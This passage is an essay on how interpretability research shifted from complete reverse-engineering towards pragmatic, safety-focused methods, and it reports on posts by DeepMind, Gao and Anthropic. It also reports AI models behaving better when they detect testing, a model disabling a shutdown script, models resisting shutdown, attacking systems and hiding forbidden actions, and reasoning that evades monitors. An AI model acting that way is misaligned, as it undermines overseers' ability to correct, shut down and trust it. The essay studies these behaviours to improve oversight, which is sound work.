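On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues turned this change of mind into advice for other researchers. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they gave up complete reverse-engineering as their team's goal. They wanted every project to have a "North Star" (a stepping stone towards advanced AI going well) and a proxy task (an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the North Star). If the North Star is finding hidden goals in future systems, the proxy task might be to give a current model a known goal and ask people who haven't been told the goal to find it. If succeeding at a task wouldn't make researchers feel any closer to the North Star, they advised picking a different task.

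Proxy tasks can also test understanding. For example, someone who thinks they know why a model deceives its user can predict which small change to the prompt will stop the deception, and then try the change.

Their main example came from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at noticing that it was in a test, and it behaved better when it noticed. Jack Lindsey's team derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When the team subtracted the direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. SAEs did no better, although DeepMind's team says that in 2024 it would have predicted that they would make this kind of steering easier. Another possible explanation for the rise, which the post presents as doubtful, is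 that the direction itself contained something misaligned, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it.

The DeepMind researchers criticized their own earlier work. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Nobody knew how low the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. They felt they had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. They learned much more from the experiment on harmful prompts because it tested a prediction, which mostly turned out to be false.

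The team gave several reasons for thinking that complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach. SAEs leave a large error that shows no sign of going away. When a researcher removes one part of a model, other parts compensate, so the effect of the removal doesn't cleanly show what the part did. Modern systems also produce long chains of sampled text, call tools and take many turns, and this computation is far more complicated than a single prediction. Some researchers have built models that are easier to read from the start, but the team saw no sign that this would become cheap enough for the most capable models. They pictured a network with some clear structure behind its main behaviour, which is where interpretability had succeeded, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb.

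They also recommended trying the simplest method first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. Once the prompt said that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and the team did not go on to study its internals. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model.

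This advice is convincing for anyone who has a good proxy task, but it helps less with dangers that no current model displays. The team recognised part of this problem. They gave the example of a lie detector that gets a perfect score on a benchmark by catching a model writing "I should lie now", but misses real strategic deception.

### The defence of ambition

The most substantial objection in the comments was that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important discoveries. The commenter wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to bring benefits within ten years. The commenter wanted more work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from the kind of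 less fundamental work the commenter was criticising.

Nanda and colleagues had partly conceded the point in the post, accepting that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs. They said their team disagreed about how much of it to do, but they thought the field already did too much because researchers enjoy it. They also admitted that it was hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded, and neither side offered a count. A later critic, yogesh, thought the pragmatic position committed to neither understanding the machine nor improving the metric, and that researchers should choose one.

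Gao's reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, appeared on 5 December. It compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by adding print statements to a program. Each statement gives a little information, but together they can mislead. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which can show a programmer at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

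Gao also disputed the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. One test is to replace a feature's real activations with ones predicted from its written explanation and see whether the model still performs well. Another is to check whether a proposed circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker versions, which still leave plenty of room to measure improvement.

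As evidence of progress, Gao compared OpenAI's newer method with a well-known 2022 circuit for a simple language task. That circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and left out the MLP layers. The newer method explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledged that the comparison wasn't like for like, because OpenAI had trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model.

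One commenter asked what full understanding was supposed to mean, since no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even a perfect answer to one question requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. If the goal is only to get more reliable answers than other methods give, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious instead of pragmatic. Another commenter defended Gao's position on different grounds, arguing that pragmatic methods tend to find a warning sign and then push the model away from it, which can teach the model to hide the sign. Better understanding might let developers fix the cause.

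The first of these commenters still liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue. DeepMind's team had likewise called reverse-engineering one bet among several. The disagreement was therefore mostly about how many people should work on each approach. LessWrong readers gave DeepMind's post and Gao's similar scores, 151 and 168.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the interpretability team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved substantially towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun new research describing a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

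Lindsey's first reason is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads activations might catch what the text leaves out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before Lindsey's post, gives a related warning that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

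The second reason is that models had begun to cause real incidents. Claude and other models had attacked people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which part of its situation led it to act. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour, because alignment training often fails to carry over to new situations.

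Lindsey had worked much like this before it became the whole team's policy. According to DeepMind's December 2025 post, his group of five usually started with an interesting question, such as what the "Assistant" character is, and tried many methods until they found something. They found objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not for guiding the search. DeepMind's team thought this approach suited a group with unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and advised most other researchers to set themselves a time limit of about two weeks.

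### Habits that changed

Researchers came to expect comparisons with strong baselines. The December 2025 post recommends spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before building anything complicated. Shone and Dunlap followed this practice in November 2026, when they tested neurons against both keyword searches and trained classifiers. The practice is not universal. In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner did not test their chosen features against a simpler way of steering.

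Controls that use randomness also became more common. Anthropic, and later Heap and colleagues, had trained SAEs on models with shuffled or random weights to test whether the method finds structure that training did not put there. Goodfire's November 2026 paper on neurons, by Tigges and colleagues, instead includes baselines that use random directions in a trained model, to test whether neurons are better units than arbitrary directions.

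Researchers became more willing to publish failures and to correct themselves. Kantamneni and Engels added a note at the top of their hopeful post about SAE probes withdrawing its conclusion, and DeepMind's team wrote of its own "significant tactical errors". According to Gao, however, researchers still have little incentive to use stricter tests, because a circuit that passes one may look no more impressive than an older circuit that passed an easier test.

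SAEs also became one tool among several, and work on them continued. DeepMind's team announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its public collection of SAEs, on 22 December 2025, three weeks after publishing its pragmatic strategy. In June 2026 Der, Kamath and Thompson began their report on a new kind of SAE by calling SAEs a valuable tool.

Anthropic now uses other tools for some of the same purposes, including the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at a middle layer. The lens averages Jacobians over many tokens, so it doesn't require training a dictionary, but some tokens contribute mostly noise to the average. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a version that sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, this version found the intermediate steps of a model's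 reasoning more reliably than the original did.

### What changed people's minds

The dates suggest that criticism alone did not change researchers' expectations. Casper was asking for useful results in 2023 and published his ten predictions in May 2024, yet DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction. The team made its March 2025 decision after its own experiment failed and a run of papers on probing, steering and unlearning reported disappointing results. Marks and Nanda's exchange on X came after the decision, so it can't have been a cause.

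Earlier arguments such as Casper's may still have influenced which experiment the team ran. In December 2025 the team thanked Casper, Marks, Potts, Lindsey and several others for making its points first and influencing its thinking. It also described its proxy tasks as extremely similar to the "downstream tasks" in the post that came out of Marks's exchange with Nanda. It added the North Star because such tasks can produce insights that are true but unimportant. This is the clearest case of the online debate influencing a later strategy, though the team had used such a task before the debate. People tend to be generous in acknowledgements, and the team also credited years of private conversation, so it is hard to say how much the public posts contributed.

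Concrete results seem to have mattered more to Nanda than general arguments. He began *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the December post, with case studies that had influenced his thinking. Bushnaq's complaint about reconstruction also followed a paper. OpenAI had already expressed its GPT-4 SAE's error as lost compute in June 2024, so the forum post probably did more to spread this standard than to create it.

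Potts thinks social standing mattered more. In his view, most negative evaluations of SAEs had little effect until influential insiders began to say similar things, and then opinion changed abruptly. He has a stake in this claim because he helped create AxBench, one of those evaluations. DeepMind's March post listed other groups' poor results among its reasons, so the evidence had reached at least one team of insiders. Potts may still be right about everyone else, since the papers were public for weeks before the post but got much less attention.

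More capable models explain a different part of the change. The DeepMind team cited rapid AI progress as well as disappointment with earlier work, because newer models showed behaviour worth studying, such as noticing when they were being tested. Lindsey's reasons depend even more on what models now do. They explain why Anthropic wanted results within months, but not which tools it would use. The comparisons in which SAEs failed to clearly beat simpler methods explain the choice of tools better. If SAEs had clearly won in 2025, the same worries about hidden reasoning would have been a reason to train more of them. The behaviour of models released in 2026 also can't explain a decision that DeepMind made in March 2025.

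The two laboratories also influenced each other. DeepMind's leading example of pragmatic work came from Lindsey's group, and Lindsey commented on drafts of both DeepMind's post and Gao's. Lindsey's published reasons are good evidence of what Anthropic's team needed in 2026, but they can't show what the team would have done if the SAE results had been better.

While some researchers lowered their expectations, Cammarata wrote in October 2026 that the outlook for mechanistic interpretability might be far better than he had feared, because neurons had turned out to be more readable than the field had believed.

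### The effects of arguing in public

Casper's list shows the value of writing predictions down in advance, because anyone could check it on the day the paper appeared. The market based on it later resolved against the optimists. The DeepMind team's expectation about harmful prompts was more informative, because the team hoped SAEs would succeed and saw its own specific prediction fail. But readers learned of that prediction only when they learned the result.

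Copying arguments from X to LessWrong also helped, because Marks's thread got longer replies there. The comments on the December post helped too. The commenter who had invoked Newton initially wrote that everyone seemed to have given up, then edited the comment to say that pragmatic interpretability was better principled than the other approaches under attack. The same person later replied that both sides had been treating each other's views as more extreme than they were.

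LessWrong promoted the March 2025 post, giving a negative result the large audience that successes usually get. With a large audience, many people remember only the short version. The phrase "engineering rather than science" made the remaining problems sound easier than Anthropic's own paper did. "Probably dead" is more final than DeepMind's written position, which allowed that ambitious work might succeed with enough time. The title *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* states as fact what the page calls a "working hypothesis".

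Potts thinks interpretability researchers worry more about their methods and minor setbacks than people in any other part of AI. By contrast, he says, when reports suggested that some supposed breakthroughs in the later stages of training came from test questions leaking into the training data, researchers in that area did not declare a crisis and kept making progress. To him, losing faith in interpretability because of SAEs is like giving up carpentry after learning that a jigsaw is good only for cutting curves. He also notes that DeepMind's team had given full reverse-engineering only about four years, when one might expect it to take 40 or even 400. But he accepts that smaller and quicker successes make more sense if the goal is safety.

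Potts has also defended the field's practical record. In 2013, researchers used a new way of visualising an image model to build a better one, and the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of language model. These are good reasons not to judge all of interpretability by SAEs, but they are weaker evidence about safety, since both made models perform better without making them easier to trust. Potts's complaint about worrying also leaves out some of its benefits, such as leading researchers to run the baselines that he had found missing in 2024.
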